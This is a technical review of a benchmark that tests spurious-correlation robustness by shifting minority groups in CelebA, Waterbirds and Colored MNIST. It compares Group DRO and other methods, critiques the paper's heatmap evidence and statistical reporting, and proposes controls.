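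They also labelled CelebA images by hair colour, gender, glasses, hats and earrings, which makes 32 groups, and again removed one group at a time. CRM averaged 63.2% on the worst group, compared with 34.3% for logit correction and 11.2% for Group DRO. These numbers are hard to interpret. Group DRO scored 0% on its worst group even with nothing removed, so missing combinations can't be its only problem. With nothing removed, three of the other methods had standard errors of 25 points or more, probably because some groups have very few test images. Removing one group is also a milder change than the glasses split, which would remove all four groups of blond men with glasses, with and without hats and earrings.

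The theorem's conditions are harder to meet than the arithmetic suggests, because the network must give exactly the right probabilities to the training combinations for every possible image, including photographs of blond men with glasses. The theory assumes that every image has some probability, however tiny, under every combination, so unlimited data would eventually cover them all. When a real training set leaves out blond men with glasses, the network has to extrapolate its energies to photographs of them. The theorem shows that the training distribution determines the answer if the assumption holds, but not that a network trained on a finite sample will find it.

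CRM also needs labels for glasses. If only hair colour and gender are labelled, all four groups are already present in training and there is no unseen combination to compose. The methods of Jo and colleagues and of Konti and colleagues need only the group labels, so a comparison with CRM on the glasses split would have to account for CRM's extra labels. Mahajan and colleagues list the need for attribute labels as a key limitation.

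The same reasoning works for the shifted Waterbirds if the attributes are the kind of bird and the background:

(seabird, land) = (seabird, water) + (waterfowl, land) − (waterfowl, water).

The assumption may be more plausible here than for faces, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto separate backgrounds. A puffin has the same shape and plumage in front of a forest as in front of a lake.

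It does not work for the rotated digits, because no sum of training combinations can contain a value missing from all of them. Rotating some of the training digits from the other three groups would bring the missing combination into the hull. For example, among digits with label 1, rotated red digits would equal upright red digits plus rotated green digits minus upright green digits.

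## How much accuracy do models lose?

Jo and colleagues tested five training methods on the shifted datasets, all of which use the group label of every training image. Two of them are Group DRO and the hierarchical method, which also prepares for limited changes within each group. The other three work like this:

- LISA trains on blends of two images that share a label or a spurious attribute, such as a waterbird on land blended with a waterbird on water.
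- DFR trains a network by ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a subset with equally many images from each group. (Its developers also used validation images for this step, but Jo and colleagues used only training images, as for the other methods.)
- PDE starts with a small subset in which all groups are the same size and gradually adds the rest of the training set.

Each method trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on the original and shifted versions of each dataset, averaged over three random seeds.

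| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 (−7.2) | 90.6 → 91.7 (+1.1) | 89.3 → 59.8 (−29.5) |
| LISA | 73.3 → 42.9 (−30.4) | 89.2 → 79.1 (−10.1) | 89.3 → 60.6 (−28.7) |
| DFR | 59.8 → 28.0 (−31.8) | 90.2 → 89.2 (−1.0) | 80.7 → 50.3 (−30.4) |
| PDE | 72.6 → 65.3 (−7.3) | 90.3 → 84.4 (−5.9) | 91.0 → 56.3 (−34.7) |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6 → 71.8 (−1.8) | 90.8 → 93.7 (+2.9) | 90.4 → 72.1 (−18.3) |

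The two scores in each cell come from different networks, because the shift changes the training set as well as the test set. In many cells they also come from different research groups, because Jo and colleagues ran every method on the shifted sets but took most of the baselines' original scores from earlier papers.

Other published scores for Group DRO show roughly how much this matters. On the original CelebA, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lists 88.9%, while Mahajan and colleagues measured 91.0%. On the original Waterbirds, Mahajan and colleagues measured 87.3%, while *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists 91.4%. Such differences are far too small to explain a loss of 30 points on CelebA, but they could explain a change of one or two points on Waterbirds.

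### CelebA: a large loss for every method

Jo and colleagues write in their abstract that existing robust learning methods "consistently fail" under these shifts. The claim best fits CelebA, where all four existing methods lose between 29 and 35 points and none scores above 61% after the shift. PDE drops from the highest score to the second lowest, although its three runs vary widely, with a spread of 11.2 points.

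The loss seems to be confined to blond men. The group is so small that if accuracy fell by 29.5 points only for blond men, the average should fall by only about 0.25 points. Group DRO's average fell by 0.2 points, from 92.6% to 92.4%, and the averages of the other three existing methods fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

The hierarchical method kept more of its accuracy, but its error rate on the worst group almost tripled, from 9.6% to 27.9%. Its average accuracy also fell by 1.4 points, far more than errors on blond men alone can explain. In a group of 10,000 people with the training proportions, about 85 are blond men. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, the hierarchical method classifies about 10 more of them correctly than Group DRO does, but makes about 120 more mistakes on everyone else. A classifier that answers "blond" more often when hair color is hard to judge could produce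 this pattern.

Group DRO loses a lot of accuracy on blond men with glasses after the shift, but it still does much better than ordinary training (ERM). Jo and colleagues did not run ERM on the shifted sets, but Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) did in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. On their shifted CelebA, ERM scored 25.0% on the worst group and Group DRO scored 59.2%, a lead of 34 points. On the original dataset, the scores that Jo and colleagues list are 47.7% for ERM and 89.3% for Group DRO, a lead of 42 points.

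### Colored MNIST: two clear failures

LISA and DFR lose more than 30 points of accuracy on Colored MNIST, falling below the 50% expected from random guessing. DFR was already about 13 points behind the other methods on the original version.

The rotated digits are probably the worst group for both DFR and LISA. They make up about 45% of the test set, so a fall of 31.8 points on them would lower the plain average over all test images by 14.3 points. DFR's reported average fell by 14.3 points, from 62.1% to 47.8%. For LISA, the same calculation gives 13.7 points, and the reported average fell by 14.2.

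The results for Group DRO and PDE are less clear. Each loses about seven points, but the spread over the three runs is 8.2 points for Group DRO and 11.1 for PDE. Two runs near 70% and one near 56% would give roughly Group DRO's mean and spread, so a single bad run could account for most of its loss. Jo and colleagues mention that Group DRO was unstable on this dataset, and they added a schedule that lowers the learning rate when training stops improving.

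A loss of seven points would still matter if it is real. The flipped labels limit worst-group accuracy to about 75%, and guessing gets 50%, so the useful range is only 25 points. The hierarchical method's loss of 1.8 points is smaller than its spread of 2.8.

### Waterbirds: an apparent improvement

On Waterbirds, the shift seemed to improve accuracy, even though the minority group contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in the test. Group DRO's accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7%, and the hierarchical method's rose from 90.8% to 93.7%.

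Jo and colleagues traced the improvement to the three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. Other researchers had pointed out the error in 2022. The wrong labels lower test accuracy and train the network to classify some birds with a meadowlark's shape and plumage as waterbirds.

Jo and colleagues corrected these labels when they built the shifted version, but the original scores came from the uncorrected dataset. The two scores therefore differed in the quality of the labels as well as in the kinds of bird. To separate the two effects, they corrected the original dataset and ran Group DRO and the hierarchical method on it again:

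| Method | Original labels | Corrected labels | Shifted, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

When the labels are correct on both sides of the comparison, replacing the waterfowl with seabirds lowers accuracy by 2.4 points for Group DRO and 1.4 points for the hierarchical method. Correcting the labels of three species had a larger effect, raising the scores by 3.5 and 4.3 points respectively, although part of Group DRO's gain may come from comparing a published score with a new run.

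Jo and colleagues give no scores for LISA, DFR and PDE on the corrected original, so the differences in the main table probably understate these methods' losses. If the correction had raised their scores by four points too, LISA would lose about 14 points, PDE about 10 and DFR about 5. This is only a guess, since wrong labels may affect the three methods differently.

The abstract's "consistently fail" is therefore too strong for this dataset. Group DRO still classifies more than nine in ten birds correctly in its worst group, and DFR almost as many. LISA is the only method with a worst-group accuracy below 80%. Jo and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of the results, where they write that "most baselines experience notable drops" on Waterbirds.

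### Does allowing images to move help without groups?

At every radius Jo and colleagues tried, standard Wasserstein DRO, which lets images move but ignores groups, scored well below the hierarchical method, which reached 93.7% on the shifted Waterbirds and 72.1% on the shifted CelebA. Both methods used the same training settings, so standard Wasserstein DRO might have done better with a learning rate and weight penalty chosen for it. The result also doesn't show that letting images move is useless, because a method that treats all examples alike puts little weight on a group that makes up 1% of them, whether or not the examples can move.

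### A second test by other researchers

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on their own versions of the shifted Colored MNIST and CelebA. The table compares worst-group accuracies in percent on the shifted sets, with the spread over three runs.

| Method | Colored MNIST, first test | Colored MNIST, second test | CelebA, first test | CelebA, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 59.2 ± 0.1 |
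| DFR | 28.0 ± 4.9 | 62.9 ± 8.3 | 50.3 ± 3.5 | 65.5 ± 4.8 |
| PDE | 65.3 ± 11.1 | 62.8 ± 7.8 | 56.3 ± 11.2 | 35.9 ± 3.4 |
| Hierarchical method | 71.8 ± 2.8 | 72.7 ± 0.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 72.4 ± 3.0 |

In the main CelebA comparison, Group DRO and the hierarchical method score within a point of their earlier values, and the gap between them is again about 13 points. On Colored MNIST, the hierarchical method is only 1.4 points ahead of Group DRO, which scores less than two points below its result on the original dataset. This supports the suspicion that a bad run caused much of Group DRO's drop in accuracy in the first test.

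The scores for DFR and PDE are much less stable. On CelebA, DFR scores 15 points higher in the second test and PDE 20 points lower, which reverses their ranking. DFR's score on Colored MNIST more than doubles. This may be because Shen and colleagues also rotated the minority digits in the validation set, so tuning on that set favours models that classify rotated digits well. That can't explain the differences on CelebA, where their validation set has no blond men with glasses. The data splits and tuning may also have differed, so neither test is a sound basis for ranking DFR and PDE.

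Shen and colleagues also built a text version from CivilComments, in which the group that changes is toxic comments that mention Black people. None of these comments also mentions white people in training, but all of them do in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for Group DRO, 39.0% for PDE, and 40.8% for both DFR and the hierarchical method. ERM, which is ordinary training, scored 36.8%, so methods with complete group labels had hardly any advantage over it. These scores do not measure how much accuracy the models lost to the shift, because the usual CivilComments scores cover more identities and are not a fair baseline.

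### How much of the loss can better training recover?

Shen and colleagues' method recovers much of the lost accuracy on CelebA. It learns the last layer from the training set, and uses the validation set to learn the network's features and settings such as each group's radius. Its worst-group accuracy on the shifted CelebA was 82.8%, about ten points above the hierarchical method and within seven points of Group DRO's score on the original dataset. Neither the training set nor the validation set contained a blond man with glasses, so a network can learn to classify most such photographs correctly without having seen any.

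Less than half of the improvement came from letting images move. With every radius fixed at zero, the method accounts only for new group proportions, as Group DRO does, but it reached 77.0%, compared with 59.2% for Group DRO. One likely reason is that the method learns features directly from the validation set, which in the original CelebA adds 182 blond men to the 1,387 in the training set.

Adding radii made a noticeable difference only on CelebA. On the shifted CivilComments, the method scored 57.9% without them and between 57.4% and 59.5% when it learned them. On Colored MNIST, it scored 73.9% without them and at most 74.2% with them. The Colored MNIST validation set contains rotated digits, so the method trains its features on the new kind of image, and its score does not measure how well it handles an unfamiliar rotation.

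The gains came with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, it was 90.1%, compared with 92.7% for Group DRO. On CivilComments, it fell from 87.8% to about 78.5%, a large loss for anyone who expects comments like those in the training set.

Jo and colleagues left out methods that infer the groups so that all the methods they compared had the same information. Shen and colleagues tested several, and found that having complete group labels did not reliably improve accuracy. PG-DRO, which uses a small labelled sample to estimate each training image's probability of belonging to each group, reached 66.7% on the shifted CelebA, 7.5 points more than Group DRO with all the labels. On CivilComments, however, PG-DRO had the lowest score of any method, at 16.1%. GIC, which infers groups by comparing the training set with a reference dataset, did well on CivilComments (54.2%) and badly on Colored MNIST (25.7%).

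Ghaznavi and colleagues found a related problem with incomplete labels. They made images with an object at the top, which determines the class, and a red or green digit or piece of clothing at the bottom. They gave DFR labels for digit or clothing but not for colour. When colour agreed with the class 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 34.55% lower than with labels for both attributes. Their own method, which selects images for retraining by loss instead of group, did better than DFR with the incomplete labels. Unlike the glasses split, their test set contained no new kinds of image, but in both cases the group labels miss an attribute that affects the score.

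### Newer methods and larger models

Some recent research on group robustness still uses the standard datasets. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies classifiers that model what the inputs of each class look like, instead of learning only to tell the classes apart. It uses CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments in their usual form, along with satellite images and tumour slides. Good results on the standard datasets would not show how such classifiers handle a changed minority group. PDE, for example, fell from first place on CelebA when the minority group changed.

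Surner and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute, and penalized the network when the basis for its predictions differed within a pair. They used a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% under ERM to 86.3%. On CelebA, where an image generator changed the gender of the person in each photograph, they reached 74.7%, below the 88.9% they list for Group DRO. The same approach could use pairs with and without glasses if someone knows in advance that glasses matter.

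The experiments of Jo and colleagues don't show how larger pretrained models would do. Pretraining matters here because the pretraining data may include the kinds of image that the benchmark removes from training. Even their ResNet-50 had been pretrained on some relevant images, since albatrosses and pelicans are among the ImageNet classes. The hundreds of millions of captioned web images used to train CLIP, a vision-language model, very probably include blond men with glasses.

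If CLIP classifies hair colour without further training, filtering CelebA's training set has no effect on it, and the shifted test measures only how well it recognises blond hair on men with glasses. After training on the filtered set, it might treat glasses as a sign that a man is not blond. Measuring its accuracy on blond men with and without glasses, before and after that training, would test this.

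## Does the loss show reliance on a spurious feature?

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy falls by about 30 points when none of CelebA's blond men wear glasses in training and all of them do in the test. Jo and colleagues attribute its errors on these men to attention to the face or the glasses instead of the hair. They may be right, but other causes could lower worst-group accuracy just as much, so the drop alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

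Gender, the attribute that defines the groups, is unlikely to explain the loss on its own. A classifier that used gender in place of hair colour would misclassify blond men whether or not they wore glasses, and Group DRO classified at least 89.3% of blond men correctly on the original dataset. If a spurious feature caused the loss, it is more likely to be glasses, which no blond man in the shifted training set wears.

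| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The split created a shortcut: a man with glasses is never blond | Adding glasses to a photograph of a blond man changes the answer to "not blond" | Edited photographs that differ only in the glasses; the split run in reverse |
| The test images look unfamiliar | Accuracy also falls when other groups change in the same way | The same alteration in other groups |
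| The test images are harder for any model | A model that trained on such images also does badly on them | A reference model trained on the test-time kind of image |
| The minority group has fewer training images | Removing as many images at random does the same damage | A random subset of the same size |
| The model memorized its minority images | It also fails on new images of the training kind | A second test group of blond men without glasses |

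Several of these could be true at once, in which case the controls would show roughly how many points each one costs.

Jo and colleagues ruled out one rival explanation with a control. When they corrected the labels of the original Waterbirds, the apparent improvement there disappeared. They also varied the radius ε and tried standard Wasserstein DRO, but those experiments compare training methods and do little to explain why Group DRO loses accuracy. They report no results for the controls listed in the table.

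### Are the new test images harder for any model?

*WILDS* (2020), which collects ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, argues that a fair comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. In one of its tasks, a detector trained on photographs of European fields has to find heads of wheat in North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and accuracy would be lower even for a detector trained on those fields.

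They describe five ways to get a reference score. The last column applies each to CelebA.

| Setting | Training data | Test data | For blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution | Train and test with glasses |
| Mixed-to-test | Both distributions | Test distribution | Train on both kinds, test with glasses |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Training distribution | Train and test without glasses |
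| Random split | Both, shuffled | Both, shuffled | The original CelebA, more or less |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together | Average accuracy in place of worst-group accuracy |

Only test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons keep the test data fixed. Test-to-test is cleaner, but it needs a full-sized training set from the test distribution. *WILDS* had too little data to use it for any of its datasets and used mixed-to-test for four. On the wheat task, a detector trained on fields from both distributions scored 63.3%, while one trained only on the official training fields scored 49.6%. Both were tested on the same fields, so harder fields can't explain the gap. The gap may understate the loss, since the mixed detector had to learn both kinds of field.

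Jo and colleagues compare the score on the shifted dataset with the score on the original, which is close to a random split, so both the training and test images differ. Suppose that blond men are Group DRO's worst group and that one in ten of those in the original test set wears glasses. If Group DRO trained on the original dataset classified 92.6% of those without glasses correctly and 59.8% of those with glasses, it would score 89.3% on the group. The published scores are 89.3% on the original dataset and 59.8% on the shifted one, so in this case the change in training images would have caused none of the loss.

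A network trained on the original CelebA could serve as a mixed-to-test reference without any new training. It would be scored only on photographs of blond men with glasses that were not in its training set, but the original test set may contain only about 18 such photographs.

The images are evidently not too hard to classify, because the method of Shen and colleagues got at least 82.8% of them right without training on any. But it may have done so partly by predicting "blond" more often for everyone.

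### A new shortcut, an old one or an unfamiliar face?

The results for ordinary training (ERM) don't fit well with the idea that the split created the shortcut. In the original training set, 98% of the men are not blond, so once the network has recognized a man, glasses add almost nothing to its prediction of his hair color. A shortcut that appears only after the split should therefore lower ERM's score very little. Yet ERM scored 25.0% in the test by Shen and colleagues, compared with the 47.7% that Jo and colleagues list for the original dataset.

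The two scores come from different researchers, but 23 points is a large difference. Perhaps blond men with glasses are harder to classify. Or glasses may have been correlated with "not blond" in the original photographs too, for instance because the men in them wear glasses more often than the women. A network trained on the original CelebA would have both of these problems, but not a shortcut that the split created.

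It would also help to reverse the split, so that all the blond men in training wear glasses and none of those in the test do. Faces without glasses are neither unfamiliar nor unusually difficult, so under both of those explanations the loss should be small. Under the shortcut explanation it should be large, because no man without glasses is blond in training. If one blond man in ten wears glasses, though, the reversed training group has only about 139 images, so the result should be compared with that of a network whose training set includes 139 blond men chosen at random.

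The direction of the errors is also a clue. If the network treats glasses as a sign of "not blond", it should make fewer mistakes on non-blond men who wear them, because the shortcut gives the right answer for those men. If glasses only make the photograph harder to read, accuracy should fall for both blond and non-blond men. The ordinary test set already has the images for this check.

The most direct control changes only the glasses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used edits of this kind to measure how far a model relied on signals they had planted in X-rays and dog photographs, such as a hospital tag in the corner. They added the tag to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the tag's class. The share that switched to that class was the spurious score. They counted a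 model as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

For CelebA, one would take photographs of blond men without glasses that the network classifies correctly, edit glasses onto them, and count how many answers change to "not blond". Some answers might change because of the editing itself, or because glasses cover part of the face. Two comparisons would help with that:

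- Edit something else onto the same faces, such as an eye patch. If it changes as many answers as glasses do, the network is reacting to anything odd on a face.
- Give the same edited photographs to a network trained on the original CelebA. Only the extra changes in the shifted network's answers can be due to the split.

Edited images would also make up for the shortage of blond men with glasses in the original test set. Under the same assumption, that set has about nine times as many blond men without glasses.

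### Fewer images, or memorized ones?

The number of training images poorly explains the pattern across datasets. The shifted Colored MNIST has as many training images as the original, yet LISA and DFR lose 30 points or more on it. If one blond man in ten wears glasses, dropping the men with glasses removes only a tenth of CelebA's minority training group. The minority group could shrink most in Waterbirds, from 56 images to about 16 when the seabirds are dropped, but Group DRO loses only 2.4 points there once the labels are correct.

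A random subset would still be most useful for Waterbirds. One would train networks on 16 randomly chosen images of waterbirds on land, test them on the seabirds, and repeat with several draws, because 16 images can differ a lot between draws. If these networks also lose about two points, the change of species may account for none of the loss.

Memorization is a different problem, because a network can memorize a group of any size if it sees the group often enough. ERM memorized the waterbirds on land in the original Waterbirds. Group DRO evidently didn't memorize the blond men in the original CelebA, since it classified new ones well, but the shifted scores come from newly trained networks, which may have done so. Their accuracy on blond men without glasses whom they had not seen in training would show whether they did. The original test set should contain about 160 such men if one in ten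 wears glasses, which is enough for a standard error of about two or three points at 89% accuracy.

### The rotated digits

In the shifted Colored MNIST, every rotated test image has label 1. A model that predicted 1 for every rotated image would get the whole group right without recognizing any digits. It would score higher than a model that recognizes every digit, which would reach only about 75% because of the flipped labels.

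No network can learn this rule from the training set, which has no rotated digits. But a network must still give some answer for an unfamiliar shape, and its score depends on which answer it happens to give. The table shows the approximate accuracy that four simple ways of responding would have if the builders had rotated the test images in all four groups.

| Response to a rotated image | Red, label 0 | Green, label 0 | Red, label 1 | Green, label 1 |
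|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always answer "1" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answer "0" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the colour, as in training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The benchmark gives scores only for red images with label 1. On these images, a network that always answers "0" to an unfamiliar shape gets the same score as one that falls back on colour, though only the second relies on the spurious attribute. DFR's score of 28.0% suggests that it tends to answer "0" here, but doesn't show whether colour is the reason.

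Also rotating the green images with label 1 would distinguish those two responses, but "1" would still be the right answer for every rotated image. Rotating all four groups avoids this, because the rotation then gives no information about the label.

Judging by the published averages, none of the five methods seems to have benefited much from the rotation. A model that labeled every rotated image "1" and classified all other images correctly would be right on about 86% of the test images. Its average would be 77.5% with each group weighted by its share of the training set. The highest average that Jo and colleagues report is 75.0%.

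The method of Shen and colleagues could learn the rule from the rotated digits in its validation set. Its worst-group accuracy of 74.2% doesn't show whether it did, because the worse of the two green groups can't exceed about 75%, however well the model does on the red ones. The two red accuracies would be more informative, because they can't add up to more than about 150% if the model uses only digit and colour. A higher sum would mean that it also uses the rotation.

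### What do the heatmaps add?

For evidence of what the networks look at, Jo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that raised the score of a chosen class. A convolutional network computes many activation maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines them as

heatmap = max(0, Σ α_v B_v),

where B_v is one activation map and α_v is the average gradient of the class score over that map. The weight α_v is large if stronger activation in that map would raise the score.

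On blond men with glasses, Group DRO's heatmaps highlight the face or the glasses, while the hierarchical method's highlight the hair. On seabirds over land, Group DRO's heatmaps often concentrate on a small area near the bird's torso or in the background, while the hierarchical method's cover more of the bird, including wings, beak or feet. Jo and colleagues write that the heatmaps "confirm" that their method is less prone to confounding features.

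The choice of images weakens that conclusion a good deal. The photographs were chosen because Group DRO got them wrong and the paper's own method got them right. Group DRO's heatmaps should look worse on such photographs even if the two methods were equally good overall, because the comparison leaves out every case where Group DRO was right. One could check this by training Group DRO twice with different random seeds and picking the images that only the second network gets right. If the second network's heatmaps also look better than the first's, the original contrast is weak evidence of a difference between the training methods. A random sample of photographs of blond men with glasses would give a fairer comparison.

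Jo and colleagues also don't specify which class each heatmap is for, which matters because Grad-CAM drops negative values. If glasses lower the score for "blond", they can be missing from the "blond" heatmap but appear in the "not blond" one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing the heatmap for the class associated with the suspected signal, which here is "not blond".

A highlighted region may also have played no part in the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of the picture. The right class was still among its five best guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet images (top-5 accuracy). Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted parts of the unused strip, because α_v is a single number for a whole activation map, even if the later layers use only part of that map.

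This failure is less of a worry for Jo and colleagues' networks. ResNet-50 averages each activation map over all positions before its final layer, so every position has the same weight. This assumes they applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, as is usual. But the maps at that depth are coarse, typically 7 by 7 cells for a whole photograph, and each cell draws on a much larger area than the one it covers. A bright patch over the glasses could therefore reflect hair a little further up.

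Adebayo and colleagues tested other explanation methods, including four gradient-based heatmaps but not Grad-CAM. The heatmaps could pick out a visible signal such as a tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for a blurred background. They could also suggest reliance on a signal that the model did not use. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people detect a spurious signal they had not been told about. Jo and colleagues knew which attribute to look for, so their heatmaps are a reasonable source of hypotheses about glasses. Testing those hypotheses requires edited photographs or one of the other controls.

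### Splitting the loss into parts

A further approach is to divide a model's loss of accuracy among different kinds of shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the training and test distributions, P and Q, on the inputs that are common in both. They define a shared distribution S with density

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

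which is high only where both p and q are high. In practice, they train a second classifier to guess whether an input comes from the training or the test distribution, and give the most weight to inputs whose origin it can't guess. For a fixed model, let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average loss at input x under the two distributions. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is the loss from hard inputs that training also contained but that are more common in the test.
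2. E_S[R_Q − R_P] is the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict employment. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method assigned much of the loss to the second term. They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another experiment, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The loss was then mainly in the third term, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

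The method fails on CelebA's blond men alone if glasses completely separate the training and test sets. No photograph can show a man both with and without glasses, so p(x) q(x) is zero everywhere and there is no shared distribution. A partial split would work. Suppose 10% of the blond men wear glasses in training and 50% in the test, and a model correctly classifies 90% of those without glasses and 60% of those with them in both sets. If glasses are the only input used in the method, 20.6% of the men in the shared distribution wear them. Accuracy is 87.0% on the training distribution, 83.8% on the shared one and 75.0% on the test distribution. The method therefore assigns 3.2 points to the first term, none to the second and 8.8 to the third. It locates the loss among men with glasses, but the numbers would be the same whether the cause was a shortcut, an unfamiliar appearance or a harder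 photograph.

The method is more informative when it uses the network's own features instead of the image. Cai and colleagues did this for satellite images from different years and regions. They compared ERM with DANN, which trains a network to make its features for training and test images hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss from unfamiliar features, but the relation between features and labels changed more, so DANN did no better than ERM overall.

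The same analysis could help show whether the loss in the glasses split comes from a shortcut or from unfamiliar photographs, if it covered all the men and gave blond men enough weight to affect the result. A network that relies on glasses would give blond men with glasses much the same features as non-blond men with glasses, who are common in training. Those features would have a different label in the test, so the loss would appear in the second term. If the photographs are unfamiliar to the network, their features should lie away from the training features, and the loss would appear in the third term. Hair that is hard to see could also give blond men features similar to those of non-blond men, so a large second term would not rule out difficulty as the cause.

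Other methods search for the affected people instead of starting with a known group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a two-stage statistical test that first looks for a subgroup with an unacceptably large loss, then for the variables whose shift explains it. It targets subgroups large enough to test, which could exclude a group as small as CelebA's blond men. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions using subgroups defined by the splits of a decision tree. Either method could identify glasses as the explanation only if the data recorded who wears them.

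## What must a report contain for its scores to be trusted?

The hierarchical method's score of 72% on blond men with glasses is an estimate from a limited number of photographs, and other photographs of such men would give a somewhat different score. If a classifier gets a share p of all such photographs right, and the test has n of them chosen at random, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

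√(p(1 − p)/n).

The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of p about 19 times in 20. For p = 72%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 3.3 points | 65% to 79% |
| 60 | 5.8 points | 60% to 84% |
| 20 | 10.0 points | 52% to 92% |

Jo and colleagues report a different kind of error, the spread over three training runs with different random seeds. A seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the images. All three runs use the same test photographs, so if those are unusually hard, all three scores are too low and the spread doesn't show it.

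On the original CelebA, the hierarchical method's worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, with a spread of 0.3 points. Three runs that classified 162, 163 and 163 of the 180 blond men correctly would produce those numbers. The standard error from the choice of photographs is 2.2 points, about seven times the spread. Averaging the runs reduces this error only to the extent that they misclassify different photographs. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread accurately. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

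### How many blond men with glasses are in the test?

The written description of the shifted CelebA doesn't give the number of test images, n, but the published scores put a lower limit on it. Accuracy averaged over three runs is the total number of correct answers divided by 3n. DFR averaged 50.3%. With 18 test images, the three runs would give 54 answers. Getting 27 right would give 50.0% and getting 28 right would give 51.9%, so an average of 50.3% would be impossible.

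A group needs at least 116 images to produce all five methods' averages, even if Jo and colleagues rounded each run's score to one decimal before averaging. This assumes blond men with glasses were the worst group in every run. The original test set has only 180 blond men, and relatively few wear glasses, so Jo and colleagues probably moved images into the test set instead of only dropping some. With 116 images, the standard error for a score of 72% is 4.2 points.

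Moving images between the training and test sets can put the same person in both. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, and *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) notes that its recommended split keeps all photographs of one person in the same set. If the builders moved only the photographs with glasses, the same man could appear without glasses in training and with them in the test. A network that had learned his face would then have an advantage unrelated to ignoring glasses.

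Repeated photographs of the same man also make the standard error too small, because a network that misclassifies one will often misclassify the others. For example, if 180 photographs show 45 men four times each, and the correlation between results for the same man is 0.5, the standard error should be 5.3 points instead of 3.3. Researchers can allow for this by estimating the error from repeated random samples of men instead of photographs.

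### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose the hierarchical method gets 84 of 116 photographs right (72%) in one run and Group DRO gets 69 right (59%) in another. If each model were tested on its own random set of photographs, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of 6.2 points, so it would be only about two standard errors.

But both models classify the same photographs. The ones that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If b photographs are right only for the first model and c only for the second, the standard error of the difference is

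√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The last column shows how often a split at least this uneven would then occur by chance:

| Right only for the first model | Right only for the second | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3.1 points | 0.006% |
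| 20 | 5 | 4.1 points | 0.4% |
| 35 | 20 | 6.3 points | 6% |

The two accuracies are the same in every row, but the evidence ranges from overwhelming to weak. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the researchers publish each model's prediction for each image.

The test compares two trained networks. Comparing two training methods would require calculating, for each photograph, the share of runs in which each method gets it right, then drawing repeated samples of both runs and photographs. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found nearly the same gap between these methods, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lucky seed. But they also used CelebA photographs, probably many of the same ones, so their result does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of photographs.

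### Which average?

Jo and colleagues say that they weight average accuracy by the training proportions, but ERM's 12.9% on the original Colored MNIST looks like a plain average over the test images. A rough calculation from ERM's worst-group accuracy of 3.4% supports this. Suppose the network is right on 98% of the images whose colour agrees with the label and on 3.4% of the others. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training images and 10% of the test images, so the two possible averages are:

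- with training proportions, 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 79.1%
- with test proportions, 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 12.9%

The second matches the published number. With training proportions, the network would have to be right on only 13% of images like those it trained on to match that number, while guessing would get 50%.

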